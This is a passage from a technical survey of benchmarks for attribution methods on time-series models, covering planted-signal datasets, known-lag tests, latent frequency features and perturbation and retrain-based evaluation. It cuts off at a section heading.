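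This method had an average AUPRC of 0.44, compared with 0.53 for both integrated gradients and gradient times input on the whole model. Its best training run reached 0.75.

The KAN method covers only the KAN branch of the model. Because the series is linear, the linear branch can do most of the forecasting, and the method would then miss lags that the model uses. In another of the paper's experiments, on a noisy sine wave, even a small penalty on the gate shut the KAN off completely. A low AUPRC for this method may therefore reflect how the two branches divide the forecasting.

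The answer key has its own problem. It lists only lags 3 and 12, but the model forecasts 16 steps at once. The newest value is at lag 1 from the first forecast and lag 3 from the third, so it matters a great deal. Adding up the exact weights over all 16 forecasts gives:

| Lag from the first forecast | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 9, 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight in the exact predictor | 2.25 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.73 | 0.64 each |

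If the method sums its scores over the forecasts, as the paper does for its KAN scores, lag 12 ranks fourth, so even perfect scores would have an AUPRC of only $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. The best run matches this value. Scoring only the first forecast would make an AUPRC of 1 possible.

### Lags that change during a recording

In some systems the lag changes over time. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) simulates three systems in which one series affects another with a lag of two steps in the first half of the recording and five in the second. The recordings have 8,000 samples, and the task is to identify the correct lag in each short stretch.

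ATEMPO estimates transfer entropy, the amount of information that the past of a source series provides about a target beyond what the target's own past provides. The score of lag $k$ is the gain from adding it to the nearer lags,

$$\delta_k = \mathrm{TE}(k) - \mathrm{TE}(k-1),$$

where $\mathrm{TE}(k)$ uses the last $k$ values of the source. A single neural network estimates these quantities for all lags and takes the position in the recording as an input.

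On twelve synthetic datasets with known lags, ATEMPO had a lag-detection accuracy of 0.98, and the best of eight other methods had 0.97. The methods differed more on the three switching systems. ATEMPO identified the lag in every stretch, even with only 125 samples per stretch. The best competitor's accuracy fell from 0.92 with 1,000 samples per stretch to 0.68 with 125, because it had to fit each stretch separately. Competitors fitted once to the whole recording could report only one lag, so they could be right at most half the time. Without the position input, ATEMPO reached 0.58 to 0.64 when fitted once.

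These results describe the data, because ATEMPO trains a network to estimate the information in the series and does not explain a forecasting model. A forecaster could learn to use the lags it identifies, but a particular forecaster might use others.

$\delta_k$ also does not measure direct dependence when the source is autocorrelated. Suppose the source is an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.9 and variance 1, and the target is the source value two steps back plus noise of variance 1. If we ignore the target's own past, lag 1 scores 0.26 nats and lag 2 only 0.09. The value at lag 1 has no direct effect on the target, but it is scored before lag 2 and so gets credit for the information they share. $\delta_k$ is therefore the wrong answer key for a forecaster that correctly relied on lag 2.

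### Networks that select their own inputs

One can train a network to drop unneeded inputs, rather than score the inputs after training. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) use this idea in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* to test for Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other, given the past of all the remaining series. They train a separate network for each target series and add a penalty that pushes groups of input weights to exactly zero.

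With a feed-forward network, the groups can correspond to lags. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k\, x_{t-k} + b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, so each lag $k$ has its own weight matrix $W_k$. Column $j$ of that matrix contains all the weights from series $j$ at lag $k$. If it is zero, the network cannot use that value.

Tank and colleagues penalize overlapping groups of lags: 1 to $K$, 2 to $K$, and so on. The longest lags belong to the most groups, so the penalty removes them first. It therefore finds a cut-off for each series and keeps every lag up to it. On a series with coefficients 0.4, 0 and −0.5 at lags 1, 2 and 3, it would have to keep lag 2 to keep lag 3.

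An LSTM multiplies every input by the same matrices, whether the input arrives one step or ten steps before the forecast. Setting column $j$ to zero in all the input matrices, including those for the gates, therefore removes series $j$ at every lag. The penalty can select only whole series, not individual lags.

Neither network was always better on simulated data from the Lorenz-96 climate model, whose equations determine which variables affect each other. With 500 time points, the area under the ROC curve for finding the correct series was 0.957 for the feed-forward network and 0.761 for the LSTM in the less chaotic setting. In the more chaotic setting, it was 0.865 for the feed-forward network and 0.875 for the LSTM. These figures measure only the selection of series, not lags.

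Zero weights are also useful for testing attribution methods. Once training has set all of an LSTM's input weights for a series to zero, the network's output provably doesn't depend on that series, whether or not the true process does. Any nonzero score for the series is then an attribution error, unless the method also counts indirect dependence, as conditional Shapley values do. Nonzero weights don't guarantee that the output depends on a series because, as Tank and colleagues point out, they can cancel.

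### Separating learning errors from attribution errors

Most trained networks have no such guaranteed zeros, so an unexpected score can mean either that the attribution method failed or that the network learned to use an input the task doesn't require. For example, lag 2 should score zero for a network trained on the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.9. Changing the value at lag 2 in many windows while holding the other values fixed shows whether the network uses it.

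| Forecast changes with lag 2? | Score of lag 2 | Benchmark's verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Zero | Correct | The network and the method are both right |
| No | Nonzero | Wrong | The method is wrong or measures indirect dependence |
| Yes | Nonzero | Wrong | The network learned another rule and the method detected it |
| Yes | Zero | Correct | The network and the method are both wrong |

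The last row is the most troublesome because two errors produce a perfect result. A benchmark that compares scores only with the generating process cannot detect the errors.

The arithmetic tasks leave little room for learning errors, because the numbers are independent, so the network cannot substitute one for another, and its error is tiny. In the subtraction task, giving $n_a$ a weight of 0.93 instead of 1 would push the mean squared error above 0.0001, even if a constant corrected the average. This reasoning holds only for numbers in the allowed range, so interventions should stay within it.

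#### Comparison with the exact predictor

On a noisy, autocorrelated series, a network's weights can be much further from the true ones while its predictions stay nearly as accurate. A network that learned weights of 0.7 and 0.2 for the AR(1) series, instead of 0.9 and 0, would have an error only 4% above the minimum. With 200 test points, chance typically moves the measured error by about 10%, so this network would look well trained.

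Researchers can remove noise from the comparison by checking the network's forecasts against those of the exact predictor instead of the observed values. Because the process is known, they can generate as many new windows as they need. A regression of the forecasts on the lags would return weights of 0.7 and 0.2, which researchers could then compare with the attributions. For a strongly nonlinear network, the regression gives only an average linear description, so researchers still need to intervene in individual windows.

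For Cardenas and colleagues' AR(3) process, even the exact predictor leaves 57% of the variance unexplained. Their test errors were 0.644 for the fitted ARMA model and 0.701 for the LSTM. These figures presumably refer to a standardized series, because always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.436 on the original scale. If so, the LSTM explained about 30% of the variance, compared with 43% for the exact predictor. Some of the gap could be chance, but the LSTM could also have learned small weights on lags that the process does not use.

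#### Several networks

Training several networks from different random starting weights helps show whether a failure comes from one network or from the attribution method. On the arithmetic tasks, LRP-prop had a correlation near zero with $n_a$, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 to 0.05 across the 50 networks. Since all the networks had learned the tasks, the consistent failure suggests that the LRP-prop rule is at fault.

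Agreement between networks is weaker evidence of success. In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, integrated-gradients scores from three networks trained on weather data had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 but rank correlations of only 0.57 to 0.63. The largest scores were similar across networks, but the order of the rest was much less consistent. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same wrong lag, and a flawed method can make the same mistake on all of them.

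A test can also keep the attribution method fixed and vary the architecture. *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (Kurochkin, 2020) simulated linear systems of several series with lags of up to 250 steps and applied the same learned-mask method to different networks. In the first system, the method found none of the true inputs in an LSTM. It found only one in eight of them in a GRU, but selected no false inputs there. The difference suggests that the two networks learned different dependencies, though the method might also work better on one architecture.

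The low recall is also hard to interpret because some of the inputs barely affect the target. Kurochkin drew the coefficients uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, so about a quarter of them have a magnitude below 0.1. An input with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.1 adds variance to the target equal to only 1% of the noise variance, so a network can ignore it with almost no loss of accuracy. A fairer answer key would include only the inputs that the trained network responds to when researchers change them.

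## Datasets with important time steps planted in advance

In a noisy, autocorrelated series, a network can learn the wrong lags and still forecast well. Researchers can reduce this risk by making most of the input useless for the prediction. They generate background noise, insert a signal at a recorded location, and train a model to predict a label or value that depends on the signal. They then compare the attributions with a mask that marks the signal's location.

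### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues built an early collection of this kind with ten designs, all using windows of 50 variables by 50 steps.

| Design | Planted cells | Versions | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box | a block in the centre of the window | over 35% of cells, or under 10% | signal of +1 or −1 |
| Moving box | a block in a different place in each window | over 35% of cells, or under 10% | signal of +1 or −1 |
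| Rare time | most variables during a few steps, under 5% of cells | fixed or moving | signal of +1 or −1 |
| Rare feature | a few variables during most steps, under 5% of cells | fixed or moving | signal of +1 or −1 |
| Positional time | a block whose variables change between windows | one | when the block appears |
| Positional feature | a block whose timing changes between windows | one | which variables contain the block |

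They combined each design with seven background processes, including independent noise, noisy sine waves and an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9, to get 70 datasets. They also used images of handwritten digits, treating one image axis as time. They trained four models on these data: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the time axis. They applied ten attribution methods and a random control, and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%.

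Most methods found the right time steps but not the right variables. When a step contained the signal, nearly all 50 variables at that step got high scores. Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the attribution method.

When a method finds the right time steps but not the right variables, the share of its total score that falls on planted cells depends on the shape of the planted block. Suppose a dataset has 50 variables, and a method gives them all equal scores at the informative steps and zero elsewhere. If the signal covers 45 variables during two steps, 90% of the total score falls on planted cells. If it covers two variables during 45 steps, only 4% does, although the method identifies the time steps equally well. For this reason, Ismail and colleagues also computed precision and recall separately for time steps and for variables.

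The input was reshaped to test whether the two dimensions were the cause. A convolutional network that read the window as an image produced maps that highlighted the box. A TCN also produced clear maps when it read a digit as one series of 784 steps, but its maps were harder to interpret when it read the digit as two series of 392 steps or 28 series of 28 steps.

Ismail and colleagues leave the mathematical reason open. For gradient methods, part of it may be the first layer. A TCN or an LSTM usually starts by mixing all variables at a step, $z_t = W x_t$, so the chain rule gives

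$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \sum_k W_{ki}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{k,t}} .$$

Every variable at step $t$ shares the same derivatives $\partial F/\partial z_{k,t}$. If these derivatives are large, a variable's gradient is small only if its weights are small or cancel. When the block moves between variables, the network needs weights on all of them. An image network's filters are local in both directions, so it does not share derivatives across a whole step.

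#### Rescaling in two steps

The same paper proposes a remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, which scores time steps and variables separately. It first sets all variables at one step to zero and adds up the changes across the attribution map. If the total exceeds a threshold, it does the same for each variable individually. The final score for each variable at each step is the product of the two changes.

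| Method on a TCN | Middle box: precision (AUP) | Middle box: recall (AUR) | Moving box: precision (AUP) | Moving box: recall (AUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Rescaling had the best result in every column, but its precision was not always better than evenly spread scores would achieve. The signal covers more than 35% of the window, so such scores would have a weighted precision above 0.35, or slightly less if the area counts the empty cut at 0% as zero. The rescaled gradient is only just above this level on the middle box and below it on the moving box.

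The method also requires a lot of computation. For a window of 50 time steps and 50 variables, it needs 2,550 attribution maps if every step passes the threshold and 300 if only a tenth do. A faster variant masks each whole step and each whole variable once, which takes 100 maps.

Rescaling the plain gradient would fail the linear test. A linear model's gradient does not depend on the input, so masking a value leaves the map unchanged and every final score is zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would rank the cells within a step correctly. But each cell's score would be its contribution multiplied by the total contribution of its step, so a cell that contributes 1 would score 1 on its own and 10 if nine other cells in the step also contributed 1. The rescaled scores can therefore help locate a signal, but they do not measure contributions.

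### How a correct explanation can miss the mask

The standard defence of planted data is that an accurate model must be using the planted signal, because nothing else in the data identifies the class. Baer (2026) warns in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such data, that this assumption fails if the generator leaves other differences between the classes that a model can use instead.

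The package builds each series as a background plus a feature, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{f}$ is zero outside a recorded window. Users can choose backgrounds such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and features such as a peak, a trough or a pulse. It computes eight measures of how well attributions match the recorded window, including relevance mass accuracy, relevance rank accuracy and the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest score falls inside the window.

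#### A shortcut through standardization

Each series in Baer's example dataset has 100 steps of noise with variance 1. One class contains a bell-shaped pulse of height 3 in a 30-step window, and the other contains an oscillation of the same amplitude. The code also standardizes the data, which could create a shortcut. Suppose it standardizes each series separately, and the pulse has a standard deviation of five steps. The pulse raises the mean of its series by about 0.38. Subtracting this mean and dividing by the series' standard deviation of about 1.29 shifts the average background to about −0.29. The oscillation averages zero, so the background in its class stays near zero.

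The 70 background steps now differ between the classes, although the mask marks them as irrelevant. If the window were always in the same place, a classifier could use only these steps and still be right more than 99% of the time. For that classifier, a faithful attribution method would put all its scores outside the mask.

#### Absence as evidence

A model can also identify a class by the absence of a feature. A classifier for Baer's dataset could detect only the oscillation and predict the pulse class whenever it finds none. For an oscillation series, a faithful explanation could put all its scores inside the window, giving a mass accuracy of 1. For a pulse series, the prediction depends on there being no oscillation at any of the 100 steps, so a faithful explanation could spread its scores evenly, giving a mass accuracy of 0.30. With equal numbers of each class, these faithful explanations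 would average 0.65.

Ismail and colleagues' positional designs have the same weakness, because a network can check only one class's position and predict the other class when that position is empty. Reporting scores separately for each class would reveal the problem.

#### Useful cells next to the signal

With an autocorrelated background, cells outside the mask can help a classifier even though the generator planted nothing there. Suppose a variable from the middle-box design has the AR(1) background and a box lasting 30 steps. The background has a variance of 5.3, which makes a signal of size 1 hard to see in a single cell. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous value removes most of this variation and leaves noise with a variance of 1. At the first step of the box, the previous value lies outside the box and contains no signal, so the full signal remains. At later steps in the box, the previous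 value also contains the signal, so only 0.1 remains.

The best linear classifier follows from this. If $\delta_t$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, its weight at step $t$ is proportional to

$$w_t = (1 + 0.9^2)\,\delta_t - 0.9\,(\delta_{t-1} + \delta_{t+1}).$$

| | Step before the box | First step | Each of the 28 middle steps | Last step | Step after the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.90 |

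About 46% of the total absolute weight lies on the two steps outside the box, so saliency, which is exact for this classifier, would have a mass accuracy of 0.54. With 30 informative variables, summing the values in the box also separates the classes almost perfectly, so a trained network could learn either rule. The independent-noise version of the dataset avoids this ambiguity because its neighbouring cells contain no information about the noise in the box.

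### Spikes with a delayed effect

Most datasets with planted blocks test whether a method can find where a signal is, but not how long ago it occurred. Leung and colleagues come closest to testing a known lag. They adapted the Spike data from the original FIT paper so that the signal takes effect two steps late.

Each window in Spike has three noisy series of 80 steps. The label at every step is 0 until a spike occurs in the first series, and then 1 for the rest of the window. In Delayed Spike, the label changes two steps after the spike. In both datasets, the first spike is the only relevant observation out of 240. A third dataset, State, comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state governs the observations and switches over time. The relevant observations in State are those that make the label change.

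Leung and colleagues trained a GRU on each dataset. The table gives AUPRC and, for the two spike datasets, the average rank of the correct observation in brackets. Augmented occlusion is a version of occlusion that avoids unrealistic replacement values, and GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input.

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
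| WinIT | 1.000 (1.0) | 0.996 (1.0) | 0.260 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 (1.2) | 0.883 (1.3) | 0.022 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 (1.0) | 0.005 (26.1) | 0.027 |
| FIT | 0.803 (1.0) | 0.002 (167.6) | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 (1.0) | 0.502 (1.1) | 0.278 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.426 (2.7) | 0.465 (2.7) | 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 (3.0) | 0.421 (3.1) | 0.022 |
| Occlusion | 0.187 (5.2) | 0.005 (15.6) | 0.027 |

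The delay barely affects DeepLIFT, WinIT or the gradient methods, but FIT drops from nearly perfect to worse than the average rank of 120.5 that a random ranking would give. This happens because FIT does not use the later predictions that respond to the spike.

WinIT's result depends on the length of its window of predictions, which starts at the observation's own step. With a delay of two steps, a perfect classifier's first two predictions do not respond to the spike and all later ones do, so the score is zero for a window of one or two predictions, a third of the full effect for three, and eight tenths for ten. Leung and colleagues likewise found that results improved sharply as the window grew to three and changed little after that. On real data, where nobody knows the delay, a window that is too short would miss the observation entirely.

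Averaging also discards the two-step delay, so the final score identifies only the spike. But WinIT computes a separate score for each pair of observation and prediction, so a stricter test could check whether these scores first rise two steps after the spike.

#### Tied scores

Dynamask's results on the spike datasets are almost meaningless. It produces nearly binary scores, so many observations tie. Leung and colleagues gave tied observations the best available rank and drew a straight line between points on the precision–recall curve. Under these rules, a method that gave all 240 observations the same score would have a rank of 1 and an AUPRC of

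$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{240}\right) = 0.502 .$$

Dynamask's scores need not have been constant, but these two measures cannot tell the difference.

Leung and colleagues note that the scores are sensitive to ties and report alternative figures for State. Without the straight-line interpolation, Dynamask's AUPRC on State falls from 0.278 to 0.038 and FIT's falls to 0.194, while WinIT's stays at 0.260. Dynamask's average rank worsens from 80 to 180 when tied observations share the mean of their ranks. WinIT therefore performs best on State once ties no longer improve a method's score.

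#### Later spikes

According to Leung and colleagues, gradient methods find the first spike but also highlight later ones, which do not change the label. Their answer key counts this as an error, but it could accurately describe a GRU whose confidence rises with each spike. The right answer also depends on which prediction is being explained. If spikes occur at steps 20 and 50, removing either one leaves the label at step 60 unchanged. The first spike is the sole cause only for predictions before step 50. A fairer test would use windows with one spike, or score only the predictions between the first spike and the second.

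### Planted drivers in a forecasting task

A benchmark from July 2026 plants signals in a forecasting task instead of a classification task. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, use windows of 96 steps and four series to forecast the next 24 steps. Each series combines a random level and scale, a 24-step cycle, noise and a background of sine waves that has no effect on the future. With probability one half, it also contains a driver that changes the future values. There are three versions:

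- Pulse: a bump lasting six steps.
- Trend: a 24-step ramp whose total rise carries over into the forecast period and then fades.
- Decoy: the same bump as in Pulse, plus a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the same series. The mask excludes the copy.

Zheng and colleagues designed the data to match the assumptions of their own forecaster, IB-Forecast. This model removes the level, scale and cycle from the series and divides the rest into patches. A gate then selects which patches reach the part of the network that produces the forecast, and the selected patches serve as the explanation.

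AUROC in the table is the probability that a random planted cell ranks above a random unplanted one, so 0.5 is chance. AUP again measures precision. PatchDecomp, a forecaster that sums contributions from patches, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) explain their own forecasts, while the other methods explain IB-Forecast.

| Explanation | Pulse AUROC | Decoy AUROC | Trend AUROC | Pulse AUP | Trend AUP |
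|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.471 | 0.343 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 | 0.755 | 0.201 |
| Occlusion of patches | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 | 0.711 | 0.565 |
| Saliency | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.520 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.310 | 0.156 |
| TFT | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
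| Random | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.031 | 0.133 |

IB-Forecast's gates rank the planted cells best in all three versions, but occlusion has higher precision on both Pulse and Trend. Zheng and colleagues explain that their training objective tends to open extra patches around each event. The patch length may also lower precision. Each patch is six steps long, so a six-step pulse that does not line up with a patch covers parts of two, and opening both gives a precision of at most one half.

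The model with the best ranking does not make the best forecasts. On Pulse, PatchDecomp had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.30 for IB-Forecast.

#### When the model uses the decoy

In the Decoy version, an explanation can score badly even when it correctly shows which patches the model read. IB-Forecast has a setting, $\beta$, that controls how strongly training discourages open gates. At $\beta = 0.1$, the AUROC in repeated runs was 0.85 to 0.88. At $\beta = 0.02$, it was 0.09 to 0.36, far below chance, because the model had opened the gates for the decoy and the explanation correctly showed this.

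Using the decoy can also make a forecast more accurate. Suppose the clean pulse measures the driver's size with an error variance of 1, and the decoy does so with an independent error of variance 4. The best estimate gives the pulse 80% of the weight and the decoy 20%, which lowers the error variance to 0.8. A forecaster that ignored the decoy would match the mask better but forecast less accurately.

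The network that sets the gates takes every patch as input, so changing a closed patch can open or close others and alter the forecast. A list of open patches is therefore an incomplete account of the model.

#### When the mask is too large

Trend is hard for every method because its mask covers more steps than a forecaster needs. The future depends on the ramp's total rise, and Zheng and colleagues say that estimating it requires less evidence than the full 24 steps provide. For a ramp at a known position in independent noise, the least-squares estimate of the rise weights each step by its distance from the middle of the ramp. The outer 12 steps (six at each end) get 75% of the total weight, and each of the two middle steps gets only 4% as much as an end step. A correct attribution would then score the middle of the ramp close to zero, so its recall on the benchmark would be poor.

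#### Planting signals in real data

In *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations*, Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues (2026) add synthetic anomalies to real demand data. The series form a hierarchy in which, for example, product sales add up to regional totals. To score one series' influence on a distant one, their method multiplies the scores between neighbouring levels along the path between the two series. This improved results by an average of 62.0% over existing attribution methods that scored all variables directly, and by 12.3% over the same methods when they scored only the variable to be forecast.

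Planting anomalies in real data makes the task more realistic but the ground truth less reliable. In a demand series, for example, past values help predict future demand even where nothing was planted, so a high attribution score outside the planted anomalies may be correct. Such a dataset can show that a method misses planted anomalies that the model demonstrably uses, but it gives less evidence about false alarms.

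### Defining the truth by intervention

All these masks come from the process that generated the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) instead derives the ground truth from the trained model. It defines a component's importance as the change in the model's output when that component is removed.

Removing part of a time series usually requires inventing replacement values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by making each series from a drawing of an artificial bird with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They trace the bird's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, which produces a series of up to 1,251 steps. They remove the wings by deleting them from the drawing and tracing the outline again.

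The classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.63 on 47 kinds of bird. Such a low score would be a serious problem if the ground truth were a planted mask, but it matters less here because the ground truth describes what the model does, whether or not it classifies correctly.

Similarity in the table is the overlap between the attribution and the correct importance, with a maximum of 1. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. RISE averages the model's outputs over many random masks, LIME fits a simple model to randomly altered inputs, and T-SHAP calculates Shapley values for stretches of time.

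| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's result to the small background sample and to the way the method treats every step as an independent input. The similarity of 0.007 also suggests that KernelSHAP assigned nearly all the importance to a few steps. If the correct importance were spread evenly over 1,251 steps, an attribution concentrated on ten of them would score 10/1,251, or 0.008. A setting that keeps only the largest coefficients could produce such a result. Scoring whole stretches of time would be a fairer test.

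The definition of ground truth also favours some methods. It measures a part's importance by occlusion with a realistic replacement, so exact Shapley values would lose points whenever two parts interact. If two parts were each enough to identify a bird, this definition would give both an importance of zero, like the two *a*s in Hao's string *aacb*.

Converting the drawings to time series adds another difficulty. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that distances stay comparable after a part is removed. But removing a wing can change the number of points in the outline, which moves later parts of the bird to different time steps. The measured change in output can then include the effect of this shift, even though the answer key assigns all of it to the wing.

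### Patterns without a location in time

A mask can mark the relevant information only if it lies at particular time steps, but some classes differ in a property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) call such properties latent features in *What about the Latent Space?* and test attribution methods on them with six kinds of classifier. A related conference paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), compares integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on simulated data in which either a stretch of time or a latent property determines the class. It notes that medical signals such as EEG recordings are often assumed to depend on frequency.

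Both papers conclude that existing methods do not reveal latent features. Schröder and colleagues also used real maintenance data with known latent patterns, and named integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention as the best candidates for redesign.

A simple frequency detector shows where the difficulty lies. Let the model measure the strength of frequency $\omega$ in a series of $n$ steps:

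$$F(x) = \frac{2}{n}\left[\Big(\sum_t x_t \cos \omega t\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_t x_t \sin \omega t\Big)^2\right].$$

For the wave $x_t = \sin \omega t$ over a whole number of cycles, the output is $n/2$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives

$$R_t = x_t^2 .$$

These scores are exact and add up to $n/2$. On a plot, though, they peak at the wave's crests and troughs and are zero where the wave crosses zero, so a reader would probably conclude that large values matter. A detector for a different frequency, applied to a wave of that frequency, would produce the same pattern with different spacing. Shuffling the series would keep the same large values but usually make the detector's output much lower.

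Marking every step as relevant does not solve the problem, because even a random attribution would then have perfect precision. The baseline is also uncertain. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that black pixels can represent missing content in an image, but time series have no equally clear way to represent a missing feature.

One solution is to score frequencies instead of time steps. If the inputs are the strengths of different frequencies, and an inverse Fourier transform converts them into the series the model receives, integrated gradients assigns the full $n/2$ to frequency $\omega$. The answer key would then be a list of relevant frequencies, which researchers know whenever they generate the waves themselves.

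## Agreement between ground-truth scores and perturbation tests

On real series, researchers have no coefficients, masks or relevant frequencies to compare attribution scores with, so they usually change the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the model's output changes. The removal test on hand-set LSTMs was an early sign that this approach can mislead, because occlusion did best on a network where it also marked irrelevant letters as relevant. With synthetic data, researchers can check the approach more thoroughly by running perturbation tests and ground-truth comparisons on the same model.

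### How a perturbation test works

The usual procedure replaces inputs one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each replacement. If the scores are right, the output falls quickly. Researchers then start again from the lowest score, and now the output should hardly move at first. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{lowest first}} - q_i^{\text{highest first}}\big),$$

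where $q_i$ is the predicted probability of the class after $i$ replacements. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a random order averages zero.

The calculation also applies to forecasts, such as the AR(3) forecast of 0.9, where lags 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.4, 0 and 0.5. Replacing the lags with zero one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, changes the forecast to 0.4, 0 and 0. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the average gap is 0.33. A method that swapped the scores of lags 1 and 3 would get 0.27, so the test can detect an error that precision and recall miss.

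For forecasting models, *NVExplain* (2026) replaces the top-ranked lags with the mean of the series and reports a pass rate based on the relative change in the forecast. TimeSHAP had a higher pass rate than integrated gradients on electricity-transformer data (99.1% vs. 83.8%) but a lower one on influenza data (44.4% vs. 76.1%). The relative change is the change divided by the size of the forecast, so a tiny change can look large when the forecast is near zero.

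Rankings also depend on what researchers measure. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve attribution methods on six datasets. Dynamask had a perfect result for sensitivity, which measures how much the attribution scores change when the input changes slightly. A method that returned the same scores for every window would also have a perfect result. But on handwriting data, Dynamask needed 55% of the input to reproduce 90% of the predictions, while integrated gradients needed 12%.

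### Choosing the replacement value

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested several replacement values on four real classification datasets. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. The table shows mean degradation scores for InceptionTime on Wafer, a fault-detection dataset.

| Replacement | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | Occlusion |
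|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Local mean | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.098 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

Occlusion ranks best of the three methods when the perturbation test replaces values with zeros, and worst when it replaces them with noise. Occlusion also computes its scores by replacing values, so it has an advantage whenever the test uses the same replacement value.

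The averages also hide large differences between classes. On FordA, a two-class set of machine recordings, occlusion had a mean degradation score of 0.205 for InceptionTime when zeros replaced the original values. Baer and colleagues propose subtracting half the gap between the classes, which lowers this score to −0.001. With equally many windows per class, the score must have been about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate certain replacement values with one class. Replacing an important value with zero could then strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it.

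Other papers choose replacements that suit their models. Zheng and colleagues replace a deleted patch with the usual seasonal pattern at the window's current level, so an evening electricity reading, for example, becomes a typical evening reading. This avoids implausible zeros, but their forecaster represents patches it does not use in the same way, so the test and the model share the same definition of a missing patch.

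*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes each patch by its shares of several concepts, which should add up to one. Replacing them all with zeros breaks this rule, so the paper also defines versions of its perturbation test that use equal shares or the average shares from the training data. It includes random and reversed rankings as controls.

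Results also depend on the model being explained. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests explanations of five clinical models with three kinds of replacement. With neighbourhood-based replacement, the paper's own method had the highest score on four models and tied for the lowest on the fifth.

### Retraining on what remains

A network can fail on an altered window simply because it never saw such windows in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this with remove-and-retrain. Researchers replace the top-ranked inputs in all training and test examples, train a new network, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell far more without retraining, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused much of that drop.

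However, the scores explain the original network, not the retrained one. For the AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9, a forecaster that uses only lag 1 explains 81% of the variance. When the mean replaces lag 1, this forecaster explains none of the variance, but a retrained one can switch to lag 2 and still explain 66%. Retraining therefore measures how much information the remaining inputs contain, even if the original network did not use it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise argues that the class information left in the modified data determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach.

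Signed scores cause a further problem because removing the highest-scoring inputs first leaves those with large negative scores in the data, and the new network can learn the class from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes this distortion and recommends keep-and-retrain, which keeps only the top-ranked inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in the data, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

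#### TimeSliver

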